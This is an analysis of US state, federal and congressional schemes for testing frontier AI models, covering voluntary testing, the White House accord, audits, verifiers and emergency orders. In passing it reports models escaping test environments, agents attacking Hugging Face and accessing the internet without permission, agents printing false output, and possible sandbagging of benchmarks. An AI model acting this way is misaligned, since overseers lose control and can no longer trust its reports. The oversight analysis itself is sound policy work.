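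Outside evaluation may need fewer people than the trade groups suggest in their objections, because so few developers are large enough to be covered. Suppose five companies meet the Massachusetts trigger and each needs four evaluations a year. Section 164 names the same three types of catastrophic risk as SB 53. If evaluating each type takes one team 20 business days, which is enough for most evaluations under the EU's Code, the total is 5 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 team-days a year. At about 230 working days per team, five or six full-time teams could do this work.

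Finding those teams could still be difficult, because they would need specialists in biology, hacking and the behaviour of AI agents, whom the developers also want to hire. The House proposal barred evaluators from taking a job with a company within a year of publishing a report on it. The ban would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but also make the work less attractive. The Senate left the ban out.

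Evaluators' independence may be harder to secure than their skill. METR relied on free AI credits from OpenAI for its Hugging Face inquiry. Such help doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent, but an organisation that received it from several developers every year might struggle without it. Under Section 164, the attorney general must arrange public or pooled funding, if the legislature provides money, and explore licensing evaluators.

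Even with public funding, each developer would pick its own evaluator and could look for a lenient one. The attorney general could discourage this by publishing ratings of evaluators, which Section 164 permits. The ratings would reflect, among other things, an evaluator's methods and its record of finding real dangers. But a new evaluator would have no such record, and an evaluator that reported no problems might have examined a safe model or missed the danger.

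## The White House: voluntary tests before release

The federal government is better placed than any state to test frontier models, because it employs the intelligence officers and weapons scientists who can recognise a dangerous answer. So far it has tested models only with the developers' consent. In 2023 President Biden required developers to report test results, which was the only compulsory duty, but President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. His administration has since relied on three voluntary arrangements: testing agreements, an executive order and a signed accord.

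| | 2023 executive order | CAISI agreements | 2026 executive order | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations of training compute | The developer's signature | A secret threshold of hacking ability | The company's signature |
| Checkpoint | During development | Mainly before release | Before release to trusted partners | Training and deployment, with no date for any test |
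| Evidence | The developer's red-team results | The government's own tests | A classified benchmark and access to the model | The company's controls and an audit of them |
| Examiner | Federal officials, who read reports | CAISI | The National Security Agency and others | An auditor the company hires |
| After a bad result | Nothing automatic | The developer decides | The developer decides | The company has promised to fix the problem |

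### From compulsory reports to testing agreements

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. Developers of models above the compute threshold had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection against theft and the results of their red teaming, which they ran themselves. The order set no pass mark and gave officials no power to stop a release, so it reached only the second step of the ladder, reporting to the government.

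Congress had never written the duty into a statute, so it was easy to remove. PPC Land, a trade news site, dates the revocation to 20 January 2025. Trump returned to safety reviews 17 months later, in June 2026, but the new review is optional, unlike the old duty, so PPC Land overstates the return when it describes it as a full circle.

The government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of the Commerce Department, kept operating after the change of president. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), its testing process began under the Biden administration, which modelled it on the safety institutes abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the body test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The tests focus on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

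Under these agreements, government staff examine the model itself instead of only reading the developer's report. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Cooperative schemes are probably best at this kind of work, improving a product without delaying its launch.

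### How a test under Executive Order 14409 works

The administration considered mandatory reviews before it chose voluntary ones, according to the Miami Herald. A draft from May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump withdrew that draft, citing the length of the review among his concerns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

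Thirty days is just long enough for one typical evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, and 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days. Fourteen days would have allowed time for half an evaluation, and 90 days for about three in a row, or for one followed by repairs and a retest.

The order's full text, archived as AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

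1. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether the model is covered, after consulting other officials.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
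4. The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet the order's terms. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public release.

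The order does not specify what form "access" takes. Access could mean a copy of the weights, an account on the developer's servers, or a special version without safeguards, from which the NSA would learn the most about the model's abilities. The government must accept terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer could hand over a model and learn little about how it performed. The order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

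Much of this process makes more sense as a head start for defenders than as a safety check on the model. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry share newly found software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If a new model can find weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank benefits from using it a month before criminals can, even if nobody refuses the release.

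However, the order is very weak as a condition of deployment. It expressly rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It mentions prosecution only for people who use AI to break into computers, not for developers that skip the tests. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, nevertheless points out that the order builds lasting institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period. A later president or Congress could make this existing process compulsory.

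The order's scope is also narrower than CAISI's, because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would fall outside the NSA's review. For government specialists to test that ability, its developer would need an agreement with CAISI. The order mentions the Commerce Department only as one of the bodies to consult, and BGR Group notes that even this was added to the May draft.

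### A framework that outsiders could not read

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the administration did not publish the result. Senators complained in an August letter that the standards were opaque. On 9 September a coalition of advocates urged Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

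There are good reasons to keep the benchmark tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to score well, or to score badly so that the scheme wouldn't cover it. Criminals might also learn from realistic hacking tasks. These reasons don't apply to the scheme's rules, such as which version of a model the government asks for and how it handles a disagreement, or to the number of developers that have taken part.

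Secrecy also makes mistakes in the benchmark harder to find. Faulty tasks can keep a capable model's score below a threshold, as FrontierMath's errors show, and only a few people with security clearance can notice the faults in a classified test. The agencies could reduce this problem without revealing any tasks by publishing how many tasks there are, how often the agencies check them and what share human experts can solve.

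By early December there appeared to be no public case of a test under the order delaying or changing a release. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August, days after the agencies finished the framework, but attributed that decision to its own tests and Preparedness Framework. The government may have influenced this or other releases in private. Because no findings have been published, outsiders can't tell whether the scheme is improving models or changing nothing.

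### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had got out of test environments. Trump then invited the heads of the industry to lunch, and he and the executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the signatory companies develop frontier models: Anthropic (represented by Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Jensen Huang signed for the chip maker Nvidia.

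webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
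2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies already organise financial controls this way, with managers, internal auditors, external auditors and a board committee each checking the level below. The structure suits the failures of 2026 quite well, because the second layer would give somebody inside the company the job of following up an alert like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems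 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The first layer also covers training, so on paper the accord applies to unreleased models. The 2026 order offers a review only shortly before release, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules apply any earlier.

Its main weakness is the phrase "as intended". Each company decides what its controls should do, and the auditor checks whether they do it. A company could intend to monitor one in a thousand agent sessions, do exactly that and get a clean report. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Like the yearly audit in Illinois, this audit checks the company's procedures, not how dangerous its models are. Illinois at least requires the company to publish the framework it is audited against,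 and can fine the company.

Under the accord, models do not have to pass any test, and companies do not have to wait for the auditor before a release or keep logs, although an auditor could hardly check monitoring without logs. The four layers are meant to give the public confidence, but none of them requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

### Who would enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and the accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). However, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

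A company that broke the accord might still face legal trouble under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which could include a company that advertised the four layers of checks without having them. But Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball observes that he left out the commission.

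The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done. The text is compatible with Amodei's view: "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

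The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines that came out of the meeting. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

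A company must therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards to audit. That could be useful if auditors help to write demanding standards, although they would then be checking their own work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, release several models in the spring and receive its first audit report in the summer without missing a deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that refers to "minimum internal standards", so each of the six companies may set a different minimum. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could narrow the differences later.

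### What the government gains by asking

The clearest advantage of voluntary testing is speed. The agencies produced a testing framework within 60 days of the order, and the companies agreed on dates for the accord within ten weeks of signing it. California took more than a year after Newsom's veto to get a much reduced law into force. Congress has been slower still. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had already made the work of the House AI task force obsolete. But the voluntary documents were quick to produce partly because they settle so little. Legislators take longer because they have to specify who must test what, and what happens if they don't.

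A better argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages developers to cooperate. A developer that could be fined for a bad result has reason to let its lawyers decide what the testers see. If the only consequence is a private conversation, it can hand over an early version, explain how the safeguards work and point to the parts it is worried about. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is an example of what such cooperation can produce. A law could keep some of this openness by barring the government from using a finding to punish a company that reports and fixes the problem quickly, while still punishing a company that refused the test.

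A compulsory scheme can protect secrets as well as the voluntary one, so secrecy is not a reason to keep the tests voluntary. The European Commission has the power to test a model without revealing its methods to the developer, and it must protect trade secrets. Classified benchmarks would stay just as secret if a law required developers to have their models tested on them.

Trump gave reporters a different reason for leaving the task to the companies, saying it is very hard for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. He had just signed an accord whose third layer depends on outsiders doing something close to that. METR's experience with incomplete transcripts confirms the difficulty, but an auditor invited by the company faces it as much as one sent by the government.

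### What it loses

A voluntary scheme covers only the developers that agree to it, and the three sets of participants already differ. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the companies that agreed to testing in 2024 or May 2026. Developers abroad, including the Chinese companies behind the best open models, have little reason to invite the NSA to examine their work. The developer with the most alarming model has the strongest reason to stay out, so good results from participants would be weak evidence about other developers' models.

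Competition makes this worse, because a company that gives the government the full 30 days before it shares a model with partners may fall a month behind a rival that declines. A compulsory test would delay both equally. Anthropic cited this collective action problem when it dropped its promise to pause.

The arrangement also depends on the government's goodwill. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement with a signature, and the next president could end Executive Order 14409 the same way. In the meantime, companies that want federal contracts may not feel free to decline an invitation from the NSA, even though the order imposes no penalty. A company on good terms with the White House might expect lenient treatment. The Straits Times reports that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that this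 affected any test, but it is a reason to want published rules and results, since the arrangement is confidential and the public now has to trust both parties. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, had already recommended a stronger approach in its *AI Accountability Policy Report*. The report proposed that agencies require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI models and systems as needed, and that the government fund the people and tools to carry them out. It drew on the history of financial auditing, in which independent audits became dependable only once common standards and legal liability backed them. The accord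 copies the layers of financial auditing but lacks both the common standards and the legal liability.

### Could CAISI test everyone?

A compulsory federal test would need a large enough examiner, and CAISI started very small. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish it. If five developers each released four important models a year, CAISI could spend at most $500,000 on each test at that level of funding, with nothing left for other work. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI credits just to study the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. If a CAISI test used as much, the remaining $100,000 would not cover a year's salary for one specialist in hacking or biology at the rates AI companies offer.

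Under a voluntary scheme, a small examiner can test only the models that worry it most. If a law made every developer wait for CAISI's verdict, a shortage of testers would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Congress could avoid this by charging developers a fee for each test, as the US drug regulator does for new medicines, or by allowing a release if the examiner missed a deadline. The second option is cheaper, but it would let an understaffed agency approve models by default. Requiring developers to give the examiner access to their models is an easier first step than requiring approval, because the examiner could then choose which models to test without delaying the others. Several bills in Congress would require such access.

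## Bills in the United States Congress: access, bans and licensed verifiers

Several bills in Congress would make voluntary federal testing of frontier models mandatory, but none had become law by early December 2026. They differ most in what they require before a model is released. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would keep a model off the market until its developer took part in a government testing programme. Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the NSA access to a model three weeks before release. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would rely on licensed private verifiers and let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

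| | Hawley's bill | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations of training compute | Dangerous capability | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for richer developers |
| Checkpoint | Before release | 21 days before release | Every six months, whenever releases happen |
| Evidence | Red teaming and standardised tests | The model's weights and software | A verifier's assessment of the company |
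| Examiner | Department of Energy | NSA | A private body with a federal licence |
| After a bad result | No pass mark, since the condition is taking part | The NSA offers advice | The verifier recommends repairs, and the commerce secretary can step in if the risk is imminent |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

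### No release without taking part

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up its testing programme, according to *S. 2938*, a summary by the legislation-tracking site LegisLetter. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure computers and staff who do classified work.

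The programme would use red teaming and standardised tests, some of them classified, to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition among these incidents. A hacking benchmark provides some evidence about the threat to infrastructure, but a threat to competition seems hard to test for because it depends on who owns a model, what it costs and who can buy it.

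A developer that skipped the programme and kept selling its model would owe at least $365 million a year. That is a deterrent for most companies, but it is less than 2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. A developer whose model did badly in the tests could still release it, because the developer would have taken part in the programme. The bill would expire after seven years.

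### Three weeks with the weights

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Warner introduced in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or would after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop the tests used to decide which abilities count. Its members would include officials from the NSA and other agencies as well as outside experts, some of them from AI companies.

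A capability trigger covers an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. However, the duty to give access has no delayed start, and the board has no deadline for finishing its tests. Until the board finished, each developer would have to judge whether its own model was covered. California's working group warned that many companies may take no action in that position.

The developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the weights and the software needed to run the model at least 21 days before release. The 2026 executive order, by contrast, leaves "access" unspecified. Testers who have the weights can remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. The bill doesn't specify whether the NSA would hold its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

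Twenty-one calendar days contain 15 business days, while the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 as enough for most evaluations. The NSA would share security guidance, which the developer could ignore, but it could not refuse a release when the 21 days ended. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements about the results.

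Under the penalty clause, a developer that fails to give access owes at least $100,000 for every day the model is available without the NSA's guidance, but the NSA has no deadline for issuing that guidance. A developer that broke the rule and then handed the model over could keep accruing fines because the NSA was slow. To avoid this, the developer would have to withdraw the model and grant access within seven days of a warning. Another clause directs the NSA to use resources provided under President Biden's executive order, which President Trump had revoked 18 months before Warner introduced the bill.

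The bill's access duty begins only when a developer is about to put a model on the market, so it would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would, however, require the NSA to give operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure a secure place to test new models against their own systems before the models are released to the public.

Warner has a second bill with the same basic design, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. On 29 September he tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The blocked bill differs from the July bill in having an AI Safety Board rather than a Risk Board and in giving federal testers 45 days rather than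 21. Forty-five days would be enough for about one and a half typical evaluations. Neither bill lets the testers refuse a release. The objection does not show how many senators would have voted for the blocked bill.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed of the bills is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write most of the detailed rules. It would also sort developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier would have the duties of the tiers below as well as their own.

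| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and summaries of internal risks every three months |
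| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer has to meet both the spending and earnings thresholds to move up a tier. A company that spent $12 billion on AI over three years but earned only $3 billion would not need a verifier, even though its models could be as dangerous as those of a competitor with higher sales. The under secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them, although better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

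The incident rule is much broader than California's. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does theft of its weights. If OpenAI's models were above the compute threshold, the attack on Hugging Face would very probably have counted. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. OpenAI staff had seen an agent reaching the internet without permission in May, so the company might have owed a report almost two months before the attack. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that one agent on the internet was only a fault in its test environment.

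### Verifiers who bring their own benchmarks

The bill's main innovation is the independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to assess a developer's safety practices. An applicant would send the under secretary a plan explaining which benchmarks and methods it wants to use, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will check that a developer has fixed a problem. The under secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

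Congress would thus avoid writing tests into a statute, where they would soon go out of date. But the developer would choose its verifier, and therefore its test, which is a disadvantage because results depend on the method. Heron's hacking score, for example, rose from 57.5 to 75 percent when an outside evaluator gave it better tools and five attempts at each task instead of one. If two verifiers were licensed to use these two methods, Heron's developer would have a clear reason to hire the one that allowed a single attempt. The under secretary could prevent this through minimum standards for assessments, which the bill requires but leaves to later rules.

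Verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the model would pass. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected harm would be $20 billion and the model would fail. The bill sets the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe as California's SB 53.

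No current test can distinguish those two probabilities with any confidence. The standard also lets a developer justify greater danger by pointing to greater benefits, even if the benefits go to customers while everyone shares the danger. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to defend to the people exposed to that risk, but a verifier would have just as much trouble checking whether a system meets the limit.

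A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had found the weakness and recommended adequate repairs. This gives it a reason to examine models thoroughly. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe except for deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill would spare verifiers most of the kind of legal liability that helped make financial audits dependable, probably because few firms would accept this work if one missed danger could bankrupt them.

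Verifiers and the developers they assess would have to keep each full report and its supporting material for at least five years. This would preserve the test results and any audit logs a verifier relied on, but it would not require developers to log what their models do. Failing to keep these records is not on the list of violations that carry fines, so the attorney general would probably have to ask a court to enforce the requirement.

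### A new model meets the deadlines

Little of this happens before a launch. Suppose, for example, that Heron's developer is in the top tier, every part of the bill is in force, and the verifier finished its last regular report on 1 March.

| Date | What happens | What the bill requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Staff begin using Heron for everyday work | A risk summary to the under secretary, normally every three months |
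| 1 April | Heron goes on sale | A public report, by the same day |
| 1 September | The verifier reports that users can get break-in code by splitting up their requests | A report at least every six months |
| 15 September | The company describes its repairs | A reply within 14 days |
| 22 September | The verifier judges the repairs inadequate | An opinion within seven days |
| 1 October | The company publishes a redacted version of the verifier's report and sends the outcome to the under secretary | Both within 30 days of receiving the report |

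Heron has been on sale for six months when the public learns of the weakness, and it stays on sale after the verifier rejects the repairs. The bill requires the company to answer the recommendations but not to carry them out. It also directs the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules could make a great difference.

The routine part of the bill has one true condition of deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, but releasing a model that did badly in a test would not break this rule.

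The verifier could examine Heron sooner, in March, because it has access to the company's systems and its duties include internal use. If it concluded that Heron's new abilities had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have to report within seven days. The company would then have another 21 days to send the under secretary its response and the verifier's opinion. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. But the verifier has no deadline to reach a conclusion about a new model, and the company may launch the model before the verifier finishes.

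### Emergency orders

The bill's main means of stopping a model is an emergency order. The commerce secretary could use one to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

Before serving a provisional order on Heron's developer, the secretary must normally warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if there is no time. If the secretary serves the order on 1 October, the company has until 11 October to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days, by 10 November. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 November. A final order issued on 14 November lasts 90 days, until 12 February, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

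The order would cover modified versions of Heron and any later model trained largely on Heron's output, so the company could not avoid it by slightly changing and renaming the model. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

The power covers unreleased models, so the secretary could use it to veto a launch. It would also have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if the secretary had found out in time. Finding out in time is the weak point, because only top-tier developers have a verifier with a duty to raise the alarm. For other developers, the secretary would depend on incident reports, public information and whatever the developers chose to send.

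The legal test is also looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, these definitions would cover a risk that exists today even if the harm was years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more, but the courts could not hear that argument until the secretary issued a final order, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. A secretary who read the definition broadly could therefore halt a model for up to 45 days without ordinary judicial review.

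### When time runs out before the test is finished

Any rule that makes a model's release wait for a government test needs to say what happens if the test is late. OpenAI proposed an answer in June 2026, in a blueprint for a federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

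In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic", because a model ships when the regulator is too busy to look at it. Khan suggests funding the regulator to match its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

The default rule for missed deadlines can greatly affect how many models go on sale before testing is finished. Suppose five developers submit models on the same day to an examiner with two teams. Each test takes 20 business days, and the deadline is 30 business days after submission. The teams finish two tests on day 20, two more on day 40 and the last on day 60. If permission is automatic at the deadline, three models go on sale before their tests are finished. If the examiner can extend the deadline once by 15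 business days, only one does. If every model must wait for its result, all five are tested before sale, but the last developer waits 12 weeks through no fault of its own.

A developer that expected an unfavourable result might submit its model in a busy month or answer the examiner's questions slowly. A good rule would pause the testing deadline while the developer withheld anything the examiner needed. It could also allow one extension and let the examiner test the most worrying models first, so that any model released before its test was finished would be among the less dangerous ones.

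Warner's July bill doesn't cover unfinished tests. This amounts to automatic permission, because a developer that gave access on time has met its obligation. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem because a launch never waits for a verifier. A verifier that reported late could lose its licence, but Heron would stay on the market in the meantime.

Anthropic proposed a stricter arrangement eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Khan compares it to aviation regulation, with a government that can block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. The two proposals differ on the most important choice in this area, which is whether the examiner can block deployment. Both appeared before the summer's incidents.

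### Who pays the examiner, and how much it sees

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its verifier. Khan raises the same problem with the auditors in OpenAI's blueprint and mentions two standard remedies: making companies change auditors regularly and having someone else choose them. The bill requires neither remedy and leaves conflicts of interest to the under secretary's rules. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

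Khan also questions whether private assessors are necessary. The federal government uses them to check cloud computing services because there are too many for it to check itself. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner, and could use classified information more easily. Khan allows that the number of assessments might grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally. Government assessors would also solve the payment problem, but they would answer to an administration that might want to favour or punish particular companies. A private verifier chosen by the government and funded jointly by the developers would partly avoid both problems.

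The bill is better on access. A verifier could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and would have to describe in its report any significant limit the company imposed. But "systems" may not include a version of the model without safeguards, which the EU's Code of Practice expressly provides for when a test needs one.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that raised the idea of using several triggers at once, defines four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit can establish. The lowest level involves time-limited audits of particular systems, while the highest involves continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

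The FRONTIER Act does not assign its verifiers an assurance level. They would work continuously and have wide access, as the higher levels require, but the bill does not require them to confirm that the records they receive are genuine. An agent that printed false output, as some of OpenAI's did in July, could mislead even a verifier who received every document they requested. The under secretary could correct this by adding a stated assurance level and independent copies of the most important logs to the minimum requirements for assessments. Readers of a report would then also know how much deception the assessment could have detected.

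### Cost, delay and federal control

Industry critics attacked the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act for its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The cost does not look excessive for the companies concerned. If each assessment cost $5 million, two a year for three years would cost $30 million, or 0.3 percent of the minimum a top-tier developer spends on AI over that time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules on frameworks closely tracked state laws, so the larger companies already do part of the work. Data sharing is a more serious concern, because every verifier with access to a company's systems is another possible source of leaks.

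The FRONTIER Act's routine checks never hold up a launch, so delay is a weak objection to it. The objection is stronger against the Senate bills. The 21 days in Warner's bill would take up half of the six weeks that Anthropic's chief executive called "very substantial", though a developer could use the time to finish its own tests. Under Hawley's bill, the wait would depend on how quickly the Department of Energy could admit each developer to a programme that has not yet been set up.

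The objection to federal control is stronger. An emergency order would let one cabinet member halt a company's most valuable product, and that secretary could be tempted to use it against a company that had fallen out with the White House. The bill requires a written finding for a final order, and the secretary must show adequate evidence at a hearing and notify Congress within three days. But only final orders become public, so for the first 45 days most people might not know why a model had disappeared. The bill would also restrain the government by making emergency orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

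Safety groups want more control. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and the preservation of strong state laws. The FRONTIER Act would provide the audits and some government-set minimums, but it would not provide examination before deployment and would override state laws.

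### What would happen to the state laws

The June draft would have blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would block a narrower set of state laws, with no end date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, enforce general laws and set rules for what their own agencies buy.

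The sponsors intend this to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also block the evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate has voted to require. A single national rule would spare developers from reporting the same incident to several states under different deadlines, and its 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days. But the states would lose some requirements that have no federal equivalent. The Massachusetts bill would require an evaluation at least every 120 days, including for some developers too small to need a federal verifier.

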